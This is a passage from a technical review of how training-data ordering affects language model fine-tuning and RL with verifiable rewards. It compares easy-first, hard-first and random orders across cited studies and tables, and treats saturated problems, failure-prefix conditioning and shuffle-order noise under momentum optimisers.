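Sampling noise in measured pass rates also affects adaptive methods, and scores of exactly zero or one are especially misleading. A problem with a true pass rate of 20% fails eight times in a row about 17% of the time, and a sampler that then drops it loses a useful problem. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) adds that a stored score of zero can only stay the same or rise at the next measurement, which can look like progress even if the model hasn't changed.

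### Getting more from problems the model already solves

As models improve, more of their training problems become saturated: nearly every answer the model gives is right. *Too Correct to Learn* (2026) links this to a collapse in the variety of strong models' answers. The usual remedy is to find harder problems, but researchers can also make the old ones harder.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that already solved 82.6% of the MATH training problems. They sampled 128 answers to each problem and selected the 2,147 problems that the model got right 121 to 127 times. For each one, they cut off a wrong answer at nine different points and kept the opening from which the model still reached the right answer about half the time. During training, the model continued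 from that flawed opening instead of starting from the problem alone.

| Training data | Average over five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6% |
| All MATH problems | 40.9% |
| Saturated problems | 40.7% |
| Saturated problems with flawed openings | 44.5% |
| The same number of new medium-difficulty problems | 44.0% |

Ordinary training on the saturated problems achieved almost nothing, while training from the flawed openings worked about as well as training on new problems. The saturated problems still provided a weak signal. With 16 answers per problem, a pass rate of 121/128 gives a group with both right and wrong answers 59% of the time, and a pass rate of 127/128 does so 12% of the time. Kim and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a group with one wrong answer out of 16 produces an update only about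 a quarter as large as an even split does. Under standard GRPO, it would be about half as large as an even split's, so training might have stalled less.

The exact pass rate mattered little. Choosing openings with a recovery rate near 25% gave 44.2%, choosing those near 75% gave 43.9%, and cutting every wrong answer in half gave 44.3%. This agrees with the signal calculation, in which the average update changes slowly through the middle of the range of pass rates.

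The model trained on flawed openings gained less from correct ones. When Kim and colleagues gave the models the first 30% of a correct solution, accuracy rose by 20.0 points for the original model but only 12.1 for the trained one, presumably because it had learned to rely less on the work it was given. Mixing in the unsaturated MATH problems also reduced the average to 42.3%, for reasons that remain unclear.

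*POPE* does the reverse for problems that are too hard, giving the model part of a correct solution during training so that some of its attempts succeed. Both methods let GRPO learn from a problem without waiting for a curriculum to make that possible.

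## Hard-to-easy ordering and why the better direction changes

A curriculum leaves the hardest examples until last, when the learning rate is often lowest and little training time remains. An anti-curriculum avoids this problem by starting with the hardest examples, but it creates others. In studies that have tried both, neither order is consistently better, sometimes even within a single study.

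### Arguments for and against starting with hard examples

The simplest argument for an anti-curriculum is that, when the learning rate decays, the hardest examples get the largest updates instead of the smallest.

Hard examples may also teach most of what the easy ones would. Mordig and colleagues make this argument for their chained arithmetic problems. One problem tracks how much milk several people have and takes five steps: 20 − 16 = 4, 4 + 19 = 23, 23 − 12 = 11, 11 + 10 = 21 and 21 + 4 = 25. Without the last fact, the first four steps solve the problem, so a model that can solve the longer version only has to learn to stop earlier. But a model could also learn four steps first and then add a fifth, as in the usual curriculum, so the structure of these problems doesn't favour either direction.

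Ding and Ye found that how much hard examples help with easy ones also depends on the task. But they measured transfer after the model had trained on the easy levels, and a model that starts with the hard levels might transfer less.

The third argument is that hard examples are more likely to have wrong labels. A curriculum ends on them, so no later examples correct what the model learns from the errors. An anti-curriculum ends on easy examples, which mostly have correct labels.

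However, hard-to-easy ordering also gives mislabelled examples the largest updates, at the start of training. If the data are sorted by loss, the gradients also tend to shrink as training moves to easier examples, which makes Adam's updates too small for a while. An anti-curriculum that drops the hard examples after the first stage can make the model forget them, just as a staged curriculum can make it forget the easy ones.

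Hard-to-easy ordering has a further problem in RLVR. A group of answers that are all wrong provides no reward signal, so starting with problems the model almost never solves wastes most of the first stage, when the learning rate is highest.

This matters less if the model can already solve some of the hardest training problems. Mordig and colleagues tried two hard-to-easy schedules, one that used a single level at a time and another that started with the hardest level and gradually added easier ones. Neither differed consistently from random order, with SFT or GRPO. Before training, their smallest Llama model already solved 39% of the hardest chained problems it would train on. At that rate, 98% of groups of eight answers would contain both right and wrong ones. On problems that involved adding ten numbers, it solved only 4%, so 28% of groups would contain both. The reward also included points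 for format, so even a group of wrong answers could produce an update.

### Early evidence from machine translation

Machine translation researchers compared the two directions years before large language models were common. Kocmi and Bojar (2017), in *Curriculum Learning and Minibatch Bucketing in Neural Machine Translation*, trained an English-to-Czech model for one pass through 48.6 million sentence pairs. Their curriculum started with the shortest sentences and gradually mixed in longer ones, ending with an even mixture of all lengths. It scored 15.2 BLEU, compared with 14.3 for random order.

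Kocmi and Bojar then ran the same sequence backwards. The reversed run did better at first, but its score fell quickly once the long sentences ran out, because the model adapted to short sentences and stopped producing translations of normal length. This is a clear case of forgetting the hard examples, but the comparison isn't symmetrical, since the curriculum ended on a mixture of lengths while its reverse ended only on short sentences. When they sorted the data from short to long, so that training ended only on long sentences, the model never reached a reasonable score. In both directions, how closely the last part of training resembled the test seems to have mattered most.

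Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Exploration of Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, avoided this problem by using a growing pool in both directions and training until the model stopped improving. They trained German-to-English models on about 150,000 sentence pairs from talks, using ten difficulty scores, five schedules and two learning rates. Of the 100 curricula, 20 finished training sooner than random order without a loss in quality. The table shows final BLEU for four of the difficulty scores. Random order reached 28.1 BLEU at the lower learning rate and 30.0 at the higher one.

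| Difficulty score | Lower rate: easy first | Lower rate: hard first | Higher rate: easy first | Higher rate: hard first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model's confidence | 27.0 | 27.9 | 30.1 | 29.9 |
| Rarest word in either language | 28.1 | 27.5 | 29.5 | 31.5 |
| Length of the German sentence | 26.6 | 28.1 | 27.0 | 30.3 |
| Length of the English sentence | 27.6 | 25.1 | 29.0 | 27.6 |

Hard-first order scored higher than easy-first order in 11 of 20 direct comparisons. For five of the ten difficulty scores, the better direction changed with the learning rate. Hard-first order helped most when the data was sorted by the average rarity of the German words. Training then took 69,000 batches at the lower learning rate and 51,000 at the higher one, compared with 73,000 and 79,000 for random order, with no loss in quality.

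Much of the rest looks like chance. A sentence and its translation usually have similar lengths, so sorting by German or by English length should give similar orders. But hard-first order did better at both learning rates when sorted by one and worse at both when sorted by the other. The orders also differed only early in training. The researchers split the data into five difficulty groups and added one to the training pool every 1,000 batches, so the pool was complete after about 4,000 batches, while the runs lasted from 47,000 to 189,000. Differences of two or three points so much later are more likely to come from ordinary variation between runs than from the order of the first few thousand batches.

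Elgaar and Amiri pretrained a 31-million-parameter model on the same 300 billion tokens in both directions, sorted by verb variety. Reversing the curriculum's order lowered average accuracy on eight benchmarks for most of training and removed the curriculum's late advantage. Direction therefore mattered in this experiment, although the sorting also changed which sources the text came from at each point in training.

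### Ten scores and three models

The largest comparison of the two directions in fine-tuning is by Jia and colleagues, who published their final results in 2026. They used SFT to train three base models, Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on the same 20,000 problems from MetaMathQA, a set of generated mathematics problems with solutions. They sorted the data in both directions by ten scores from five families:

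- problem difficulty: number of reasoning steps, symbol complexity, a rating of how hard the problem is to understand, and pass rate
- surprisal: perplexity of the whole answer, and a token-level version
- confidence: the gap between the model's top two choices
- uncertainty: entropy of the whole answer, and a token-level version
- variability: the variance p(1 − p)

They tested each model on 512 problems from each of five sets: held-out MetaMathQA; ASDiv and GSM8K, which contain school word problems; and MathBench and MATH, which are harder.

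The table counts the test sets, out of five, on which easy-to-hard order beat hard-to-easy order. A high pass rate or a large gap counts as easy. The table omits variance, which doesn't measure difficulty.

| Score | Gemma 4B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning steps | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Symbol complexity | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Difficulty of understanding | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Pass rate | 3 | 5 | 2 |
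| Perplexity of the answer | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Token-level perplexity | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Top-two gap | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Entropy of the answer | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Token-level entropy | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Total out of 45 | 36 | 16 | 25 |

Easy-to-hard order did better in 77 of the 135 comparisons, but hard-to-easy order sometimes did much better. Llama scored 70.9% on GSM8K when its training data ran from many reasoning steps to few, 60.4% when the data ran from few to many, and 62.5% when the order was random. With perplexity as the measure of difficulty instead, easy-to-hard order scored higher, at 65.4% against 60.2% for hard-to-easy.

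Jia and colleagues also ran a coarser version of every experiment, in which they divided the data into three difficulty groups and shuffled the examples within each. These runs help show whether the reversals are real. The next table shows Llama's accuracy on GSM8K.

| Score | Full sort: easy first | Full sort: hard first | Three groups: easy first | Three groups: hard first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
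| Reasoning steps | 60.4% | 70.9% | 64.3% | 69.9% |
| Perplexity of the answer | 65.4% | 60.2% | 68.2% | 60.7% |
| Token-level perplexity | 67.8% | 66.0% | 59.2% | 60.9% |
| Token-level entropy | 70.1% | 56.8% | 63.5% | 62.5% |

The reversal between reasoning steps and perplexity appears in both versions. With reasoning steps, the better direction also differed fairly consistently between models. Across five test sets and both versions, Gemma did better with easy-to-hard order in nine of ten comparisons, while Mistral and Llama each did better with hard-to-easy order in nine of ten. However, a model's five test results aren't independent, so its ten comparisons amount to two pairs of training runs. Across all ten scores, the two versions favoured the same direction in 94 of 150 cases, compared with about 75 expected by chance.

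### What might decide the direction

Jia and colleagues attribute changes in which order works better to the strength of the model, the difficulty of the task and the type of score. In their introduction, they say that stronger models benefit from easy-to-hard order on simpler tasks, while hard-to-easy order is often better for weaker models or harder tasks. But when they discuss the problem-difficulty scores, they say that hard-to-easy order generally does better on simpler test sets and easy-to-hard order on harder ones.

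The results don't fit the claim about model strength. After training in random order, Llama averaged 50.5% over the five test sets, Mistral 47.7% and Gemma 47.0%. The results favoured easy-to-hard order most for Gemma, even though it was the weakest model, and least for Mistral, which was barely stronger. Three models from different families are too few to separate the effect of strength from the effects of their other differences.

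Task difficulty makes only a small difference to which order works better. Easy-to-hard order did better in 27 of 54 comparisons on ASDiv and GSM8K, and in 34 of 54 on MathBench and MATH. If the difference is real, it supports the claim in the results section and contradicts the one in the introduction.

There is more evidence that the better direction depends on the type of difficulty score. Jia and colleagues report that when examples were ranked by the perplexity of the answer, easy-to-hard order did better in 11 of 15 comparisons, including all ten for Gemma and Llama. With both entropy scores, it did better for every model on held-out MetaMathQA problems.

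Token-level perplexity and token-level entropy should be almost interchangeable as difficulty scores, but they gave different results. Token-level perplexity is the exponential of the average token entropy. If token-level entropy is also an average over each answer, the two scores put the examples in nearly the same order. Yet the better direction was the same for both in only 7 of 15 comparisons with the full sort and 9 of 15 with three groups. With the full sort from hard to easy, Llama's accuracy on GSM8K was 66.0% using one score and 56.8% using the other. Variation between runs could explain this gap, and if it does, it could also explain many of the differences between other scores.

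The learning rate probably doesn't explain much here. Each run made three passes through the data, and the rate rose over the first 10% of training, then followed a cosine decay. If every pass used the sorted order, the first half of the list received about 53% of the summed learning rate and the second half 47%. Later passes also repeat the early examples, which limits forgetting. The researchers kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which could come from any point in a pass.

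Jia and colleagues also conclude that sorting by problem difficulty or by the top-two gap consistently beats random order. Across all ten sorting scores and both directions, sorted runs beat random order in 177 of 300 comparisons. They won only 25 of 60 on held-out MetaMathQA, and none of Mistral's 20 sorted runs beat random order on MATH. Each model had only one random-order result per test set, so if that result was unusually low, all 20 of the model's sorted runs would look better on that test set.

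Some of the examples in the paper's text don't match its tables. The text attributes a 4.7-point gain on ASDiv to sorting by reasoning steps, but the gain came from sorting by pass rate. The text also reports a 7.6-point gain on MathBench, but that gain was on GSM8K, and the same run did worse than random order on MathBench.

### When "reverse" means easy first

Part of the disagreement about direction comes from labels. Jia and colleagues define a forward curriculum as easy to hard, but they use arrows to mark whether a score rises or falls during training. Their "reverse" order for the top-two gap therefore arguably runs from easy to hard. The same applies to pass rate, if the arrows work the same way there.

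Mistral did better with hard problems first by one measure of difficulty and with easy problems first by another. Jia and colleagues say it consistently does better with reverse order across the problem-difficulty scores, but reverse order doesn't always put hard problems first. For reasoning steps, it starts with the problems that have the most steps. For pass rate, where reverse order won on all five test sets, it starts with the problems Mistral solves most often.

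Variance is highest for problems the model solves about half the time, so sorting by variance in either direction does not order problems from easy to hard. Starting with the highest-variance problems beat the reverse order in 12 of 15 comparisons. This is evidence for starting with problems of medium difficulty, though Jia and colleagues present it as a win for reverse curricula. The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because Mistral's results for rising variance are identical to its results for rising pass rate, probably through a copying error. Without Mistral, the count is 7 of 10.

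An appendix to the paper also uses "forward" for a different method, which keeps the data in random order and gives more weight to tokens the model finds hard. With the top-two gap, this method beat giving more weight to easy tokens in all six comparisons. That result concerns token weighting rather than data order, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that starting with confident examples usually worked better.

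In *ReOrder-OPD*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also report that a descending order works best, and their order, too, probably puts the easier material first. They studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes an answer and a stronger teacher model gives feedback on each token. They scored each problem by how often the teacher could correctly complete the student's partial answers. Starting with the highest scores beat both random order and the reverse order on the same problems. With an estimate of the score that takes less compute, the method beat random order by 1.1 to 2.6 points for five student models, averaged over three seeds. The score measures how reliable the teacher's feedback is, so the method resembles starting with clean data at least as much as starting with easy data.

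### Training only on hard examples

In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) tested which examples to use, not what order to put them in, although the paper sounds like support for an anti-curriculum. They measured how often each model solved each GSM8K training problem, then used GRPO to train it on only the easiest, middle or hardest tenth of the problems, or on a random tenth. The table shows the gain in test accuracy, in percentage points.

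| Model | Easiest | Middle | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

Training on the hardest problems worked best for every model, but training on a random tenth came within five points. Training on the easiest problems did much worse than either, though the gap almost disappeared for Llama, which was weaker at the start and had more to learn from easy problems. The gains of up to 47% claimed in the abstract are larger than any in the paper's main results.

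The reason is that the easiest problems provide little reward signal. The model learns from a training step only when its answers to the same problem receive different rewards. For Qwen3-4B, this happened in 34% of steps on the hardest problems and 4% on the easiest, which the model soon solved every time. Across all models and subsets, gains tended to be larger when rewards differed in a larger share of steps.

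Pikus and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B on 15 much harder competition problems. Training on the hardest subset raised the number the model solved within eight attempts from five (33.3%) to six (40.0%). Their second task, tracking objects as people swap them, had only 125 training problems, so each subset contained about 12.

No run moved from one difficulty level to another, so these results can't show whether hard problems should come first. If a model trained on all the data from hard to easy, nearly every group in the last stage would be unanimous, so the model would hardly change during that stage. Leaving out those problems would save computing power whether the remaining ones were ordered or shuffled.

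These models could also still solve some of the hardest tenth of GSM8K, as the 34% of usable steps shows. Training only on hard problems mostly failed in Parashar and colleagues' Blocksworld runs, where the models could solve almost none of those problems at the start.

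## Controlled tests against random order

Comparing easy-first with hard-first training doesn't show whether either beats random order. The most systematic test of this in fine-tuning, by Mordig and colleagues, found no consistent difference between curricula and random order. Earlier studies of language models mostly found the same, but two fine-tuning methods from 2026 beat random order.

### Problems with exact difficulty levels

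Mordig and colleagues used three kinds of generated problem whose structure determines their difficulty. Two are the arithmetic problems discussed earlier, which involve either chaining steps together (LinearDepth) or adding up many quantities (PartWhole). The third is knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which each character always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out which are which. The researchers trained models on the lower difficulty levels and tested them on those levels and on harder ones.

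| Problems | Difficulty | Training levels | Harder test levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearDepth | Number of steps | 1–5 | 6–18 |
| PartWhole | Number of quantities to add | 2–10 | 11–19 |
| Knights and knaves | Number of characters | 3–6 | 7–10 |

The tests used six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, trained with either GRPO or SFT on worked solutions. They compared random order with four schedules: one difficulty level at a time from easy to hard, one level at a time from hard to easy, a growing pool that started with the easiest level, and a growing pool that started with the hardest.

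These schedules also changed how often each difficulty level was sampled. On LinearDepth, the hardest training level made up about 7% of the draws when the pool grew from easy to hard, 20% in random order, and 33% in the one-level-at-a-time curriculum, which spent extra time on its last level. Despite these differences, no schedule consistently beat random order.

The table shows accuracy on the hardest test problems after GRPO, with the curriculum that used one level at a time.

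| Problems | Model | Before training | Random order | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearDepth, 11–18 steps | Llama 3.2 1B | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| | Qwen3 0.6B | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| | Qwen3 1.7B | 69% | 75% | 76% |
| PartWhole, 16–19 quantities | Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 53% | 52% |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 10% | 87% | 85% |

The curriculum had a slight edge on LinearDepth. It was ahead in 16 of 24 comparisons for these four models and behind in two, counting levels 6 to 10 separately and the longer problems together. Its average lead was about one point. But on the harder PartWhole problems, random order was ahead in 9 of 12 comparisons for the two Llama models. Even if the LinearDepth edge is real, it doesn't extend to PartWhole, which is also simple arithmetic.

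The experiment could easily miss an effect of one or two points. It used 128 test problems per level, so a score of 60% on one level has a standard error of about 4 points. The error bars come from resampling the test results, so they leave out variation between training runs, and the researchers report no repeated runs. They chose the learning rates with sweeps but used the same rate for every schedule. Still, the result recurs across models, tasks and training methods, so the experiment would probably have shown a large general benefit if there were one.

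The knights-and-knaves runs with GRPO are a weaker test than the others. They drew about 10,000 puzzles in batches of 256, or only about 40 batches, and used a lower learning rate. Training improved accuracy less on these puzzles than on LinearDepth, so the order of the data could make less difference.

Some models scored lower on the harder PartWhole problems and puzzles after SFT than before it. Mordig and colleagues suspect that these models had memorised features of the training problems. GRPO generally improved accuracy on harder problems if the model could already solve some of them. However, the SFT runs trained small added matrices while the GRPO runs updated the whole model, so the two methods differed in more than the training signal.

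Answer lengths also barely differed between schedules. Mordig and colleagues suggest that order doesn't change how deeply a model reasons, which could explain the similar accuracy. But the lengths might be similar because the accuracy is, since models that solve the same problems equally well would probably write answers of about the same length.

They limit their conclusion to medium-sized models, synthetic problems and fixed schedules. They compared final accuracy, not how fast the models learned, although their training plots for two models show no consistent difference between random order and the growing pool. Their training data has no wrong answers, so they did not test one of the conditions in which Wu and colleagues found that curricula helped image classifiers. Most of their models could solve some of the hardest training problems from the start, whereas Parashar and colleagues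 found much larger differences between schedules, in both directions, on tasks where models initially earned almost no reward.

### Earlier null results

Tests on older language models gave similar results. In *Do Data-based Curricula Work?*, Surkov, Mosin and Yamshchikov (2021) built curricula by combining several measures of text complexity with five sampling schedules, then used them to fine-tune BERT to classify the sentiment of tweets and to detect partisan news. No curriculum improved final accuracy. On the tweets, a few combinations came within 10% of their final accuracy up to 3% sooner than random order, but others took longer.

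They also trained T5, a model that turns one text into another, to translate from English to German. Random order scored 18.3 BLEU. Starting with easy examples and gradually adding harder ones, following Platanios and colleagues' root function, scored 10.1 to 10.3. Starting with all the data and gradually dropping the easiest examples scored 17.4 to 18.4.

Poor pacing could explain much of the growing pool's low score. Under the paper's formula, the pool reached the full dataset only at the last training step, so training hardly ever included the hardest sentences. Surkov and colleagues used the models' default settings, though the learning rate did not seem to change their conclusion.

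*Curriculum Learning for Language Modeling* (Campos, 2021) shows how a change in sampling can look like a benefit of order. Campos pretrained ELMo, a recurrent language model, on a small and a larger collection of Wikipedia text. The original program shuffled the lines and went through them once, but the curricula required a new sampler that drew single lines with replacement. Campos therefore also ran the new sampler without a curriculum and with a random one. The table shows scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

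| Pretraining | 2 million words | 103 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Original sampler, random order | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| New sampler, random order | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| New sampler, random curriculum | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| New sampler, best curriculum | 0.63 | 0.66 |

On the small collection, the best curricula beat ordinary training by 0.04, but the new sampler alone accounts for 0.03 of that, which shows why the baseline needs the same sampler. On the larger collection, ordinary training did best. The new sampler also made the models much worse at predicting text. Even without a curriculum, it raised perplexity on the small collection from 151 to 770. The experiment is therefore a poor test of how well a properly working curriculum could do.

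Curricula were also the most popular approach in the first BabyLM challenge, a 2023 contest to train language models on no more than 100 million words. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, report that 13 of the 31 teams tried a curriculum and most of them found no consistent improvement. These teams sorted text by length, word frequency, grammatical complexity and other measures. One team, CLIMB, won an award for its negative results after testing several kinds of curriculum against careful baselines.

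One curriculum entry did well, probably the winner of the contest's least restricted track. That team trained its model on one source at a time but shuffled the order of the sources every epoch. It also created many extra training samples by recombining pieces of text, so its success is weak evidence about easy-to-hard ordering. Comparisons between entries are also uncontrolled, because the teams used different model designs and amounts of training.

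### Stability in long pretraining runs

Two measures showed the late instability that Elgaar and Amiri found in small models pretrained in random order. The first, gradient noise scale, is the variance of the batch gradients divided by the squared length of the average gradient. It was higher under random order in models with 14 to 70 million parameters. The second, singular entropy, rises by their definition when a few directions dominate the model's output layer, a sign that a small model is running out of capacity. Under random order, it rose sharply late in training in models with up to 160 million parameters. Most small models had no such rise after 10 to 60 billion tokens, when the orders looked much alike, so a shorter experiment would not have shown it.

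Every order used the same training settings, taken from Pythia, a family of models trained on shuffled data, so the settings probably didn't favour the curricula. But the random baseline was a single shuffle, and only the 14- and 31-million-parameter models had three seeds. Sorting also changed the mix of sources over time. Fine-tuning rarely lasts long enough for this kind of late deterioration, so the results give little reason to expect a similar benefit from ordering fine-tuning data.

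### Sorting one epoch and shuffling the next

*Fine-Grained Data Ordering Improves Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest positive result for SFT. Its method, Fine-Grained Order Fine-Tuning, trains for two epochs, the first sorted from easy to hard and the second shuffled. It divides the sorted data into blocks and shuffles the examples within each block to keep some variety in the first epoch. Each example's difficulty score gives equal weight to the model's loss on it and to an estimate of how unlikely it was to be in the pretraining data.

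They fine-tuned four models on mathematics and code. One baseline ordered the first epoch from hard to easy, and another mixed difficulties evenly, so that every 1% of the data held both easy and hard examples. Both baselines used shuffled data in the second epoch. The table shows average scores on two mathematics tests and four code tests.

| Model | Random order | Easy to hard, then shuffled | Hard to easy, then shuffled | Evenly mixed, then shuffled | Easy to hard twice |
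|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 17.5 | 19.2 | 18.3 | 18.1 | 17.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.0 | 50.7 | 48.5 | 48.0 | 41.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 51.4 | 55.7 | 52.1 | 52.4 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 62.7 | 64.3 | 62.1 | 62.7 | 56.2 |

The method beat random order with all four models, by 1.6 to 4.3 points. The paper reports an average gain of 2.4%. In a separate test of continued pretraining on code, the smallest Llama model gained 1.4 points. The models trained on the same examples for two epochs in every order, so the gains don't come from extra data or repetition.

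Chance may explain some of the gains. The evenly mixed order is close to a random shuffle, yet its average score was up to one point above or below random order's. Gains of 1.6 or 1.7 points aren't much larger, although Gemma's gain of 4.3 clearly is. Hu and colleagues tested each model twice and averaged the results, which reduces noise from testing but not variation between training runs. Two of the code tests use the same problems as the other two, with stricter checks, so the six scores are not independent.

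The tuning also favours the new method, because Hu and colleagues chose the equal weighting after comparing versions of the score on the same code benchmarks, while the random baseline had no such setting to tune. Gemma averaged 59.5 on the code tests when loss was the only measure of difficulty, compared with 58.5 for random order and 63.8 for the combined score. Most of the gain over random order therefore depended on the estimate of what the model had seen in pretraining.

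Shuffling the second epoch was essential for two of the models. When both epochs ran from easy to hard, Llama 8B ended 8.0 points below random order and Qwen ended 6.5 points below it. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, Llama fell from 67.1% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues suspect overfitting. Forgetting is another possibility, because the second sorted epoch also ended on hard examples.

### Adding usefulness to difficulty

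*Difficulty Is Not Enough* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, AAAI 2026) argues that sorting by difficulty alone wastes the start of training on things a pretrained model already knows. Its method represents texts as points in space, with one set for what the model knows and another for the target material. An example's difficulty is how far adding it would shift the first set, and its utility is how much closer it would bring the first set to the second. Training starts with the examples that have the lowest ratio of difficulty to utility.

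The program draws examples at random from a window that gradually expands to cover the whole dataset. It doesn't reuse examples, so it avoids the extra repetition of easy ones that occurs in an ordinary growing pool.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked mathematics solutions. The table shows four of their seven tests and the average of all seven.

| Test | Before training | Random order | Sorted by perplexity | Difficulty and utility |
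|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.5% | 80.4% | 77.6% | 81.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 23.3% | 20.0% | 26.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 23.3% | 16.7% | 23.3% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.4% | 54.6% | 58.4% | 57.7% |
| Average of all seven | 54.7% | 53.8% | 52.8% | 55.2% |

The conventional curriculum, sorted by perplexity, did worse than random order on all three mathematics tests. The new method beat random order by an average of 1.4 points, but about a third of that lead comes from one extra correct answer on the 30-problem AIME 2024. All the fine-tuned models became much worse at following instructions, though both curricula made the decline 3 to 4 points smaller.

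In a second experiment, the researchers continued pretraining an 8-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens of mathematical text. The new method reached a validation loss in 2,000 steps that random order took 3,000 steps to reach. The final losses were almost identical, at 1.4262 and 1.4267, so the method's advantage in loss was speed. But its average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 1.9 points higher than with random order.

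Jiang and colleagues do not report repeating their runs with different random seeds. For pretraining, they tried five speeds for expanding the window and used the best, but they used a slower one for SFT. The score also uses information about the target material, which random ordering does not use. An early lead in validation loss may therefore come from seeing the most relevant examples sooner, whether or not they are easy.

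### Similar peaks but possibly steadier training

Order could also make training more reliable without improving the best result. In *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026), Vijayakumar, Timofte and Ignatov fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to write code for image classifiers. Each prompt included existing designs as references, which closely resembled one successful design in the early stages and were more varied in later stages. In each round, the model wrote 15 classifiers, and the ones that worked became its training data.

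The researchers compared the curriculum with one random ordering of five stages. The score is the share of classifiers that worked, multiplied by the accuracy of the best one.

| Stage | Best round: curriculum | Best round: random order | Average: curriculum | Average: random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium similarity, 2 references | 0.322 | 0.258 | 0.215 | 0.142 |
| Medium similarity, 3 references | 0.388 | 0.387 | 0.265 | 0.282 |
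| Low similarity, 2 references | 0.516 | 0.516 | 0.368 | 0.322 |
| Low similarity, 3 references | 0.322 | 0.387 | 0.254 | 0.287 |
| Low similarity, 4 references | 0.33 | 0.387 | 0.20 | 0.161 |

Neither order consistently had better peaks. The curriculum had the higher average in three stages and random order in two. With random order, all 15 classifiers failed in one round, which never happened with the curriculum. Vijayakumar and colleagues conclude that order mainly affects reliability.

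A round in which all 15 classifiers failed is weak evidence for that conclusion. On average, about 15% of the classifiers in that stage worked. At a steady 15% success rate, all 15 would fail about 9% of the time, so the chance of at least one such failure in seven rounds would be nearly even. The random sequence also leaves out the curriculum's initial high-similarity stage, so the two runs may not have had equal training.

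A separate test raises doubts about the curriculum itself. In the low-similarity stage with two references, 7% of the curriculum model's classifiers worked in its best round, compared with 47% for the original model without the earlier stages. An automatic repair that added missing pieces of code brought both to 53%. Vijayakumar and colleagues suspect that repeatedly merging the updates into the model had made it worse at following the required format. They describe their results as preliminary.

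### The tests side by side

The table leaves out Jia and colleagues' comparison of ten difficulty scores, described earlier.

| Study | Setting | Budget control | Repeat runs | Outcome against random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mordig and colleagues | SFT and RLVR, synthetic reasoning, 0.6B–9B | Equal updates | None reported | No consistent difference |
| Surkov and colleagues | BERT and T5, three language tasks | Default settings | One translation score per setting | Mostly equal or worse |
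| Campos | ELMo pretraining | Ten epochs, but a different sampler | One score per setting | Small-data gain, mostly from the sampler |
| Warstadt and colleagues | Contest with up to 100 million words | Data limit only | Varied by team | Mostly no consistent gain |
| Elgaar and Amiri | Pretraining, 14M–1B | Same text and settings | Three seeds for the two smallest models | More stable in small models |
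| Hu and colleagues | SFT on mathematics and code, 1B–8B | Same data, two epochs | Each model tested twice | 1.6 to 4.3 points higher |
| Jiang and colleagues | SFT on mathematics, 7B | Same data | None reported | 1.4 points higher; perplexity order 1.0 lower |
| Vijayakumar and colleagues | Writing image classifiers, 7B | Same five stages, but self-generated data | One run per order | Similar peaks, possibly steadier |

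## Why positive results often fail to repeat

Few of the studies compared above trained each schedule more than once. With one run per schedule, a curriculum can score higher than random order just because that particular shuffle was unusually bad or the test questions happened to suit the curriculum. The more schedules researchers try, the more likely it is that at least one will beat random order by chance.

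### Why the shuffle affects the result

Order noise is the variation in results that comes only from which random shuffle a run uses. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) explains why the usual optimisers produce more order noise than plain gradient descent.

Suppose a model trains on two batches, A and B, with gradients g_A and g_B at the starting point. With plain gradient descent, both orders move the parameters by about −η(g_A + g_B), where η is the learning rate. The end points differ only because the first step slightly changes the gradient on the second batch. The difference is about η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B), where H_A and H_B describe how quickly each gradient changes as the parameters move. Making the learning rate ten times smaller makes the difference about a hundred times smaller.

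Momentum uses the same running average of gradients, m, as Adam, with a decay factor β, and moves the parameters by −ηm, so each gradient takes effect gradually over many steps. After K steps, the gradient from step r has taken effect with weight 1 − β^(K−r+1). With the usual β of 0.9 and 16 steps, this weight is 0.81 for the first batch and 0.10 for the last. Swapping two batches swaps their weights, so with momentum the difference is proportional to η instead of η². The same applies to AdamW.

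The table shows this for a single parameter w that starts at 1. The gradient is w on batch A and 3(w − 2) on batch B.

| Optimiser | Learning rate | A then B | B then A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 0.1 | 1.2300 | 1.1700 | 0.0600 |
| Plain gradient descent | 0.01 | 1.0203 | 1.0197 | 0.0006 |
| Momentum | 0.1 | 1.0113 | 1.0467 | 0.0354 |
| Momentum | 0.01 | 1.0011 | 1.0047 | 0.0036 |

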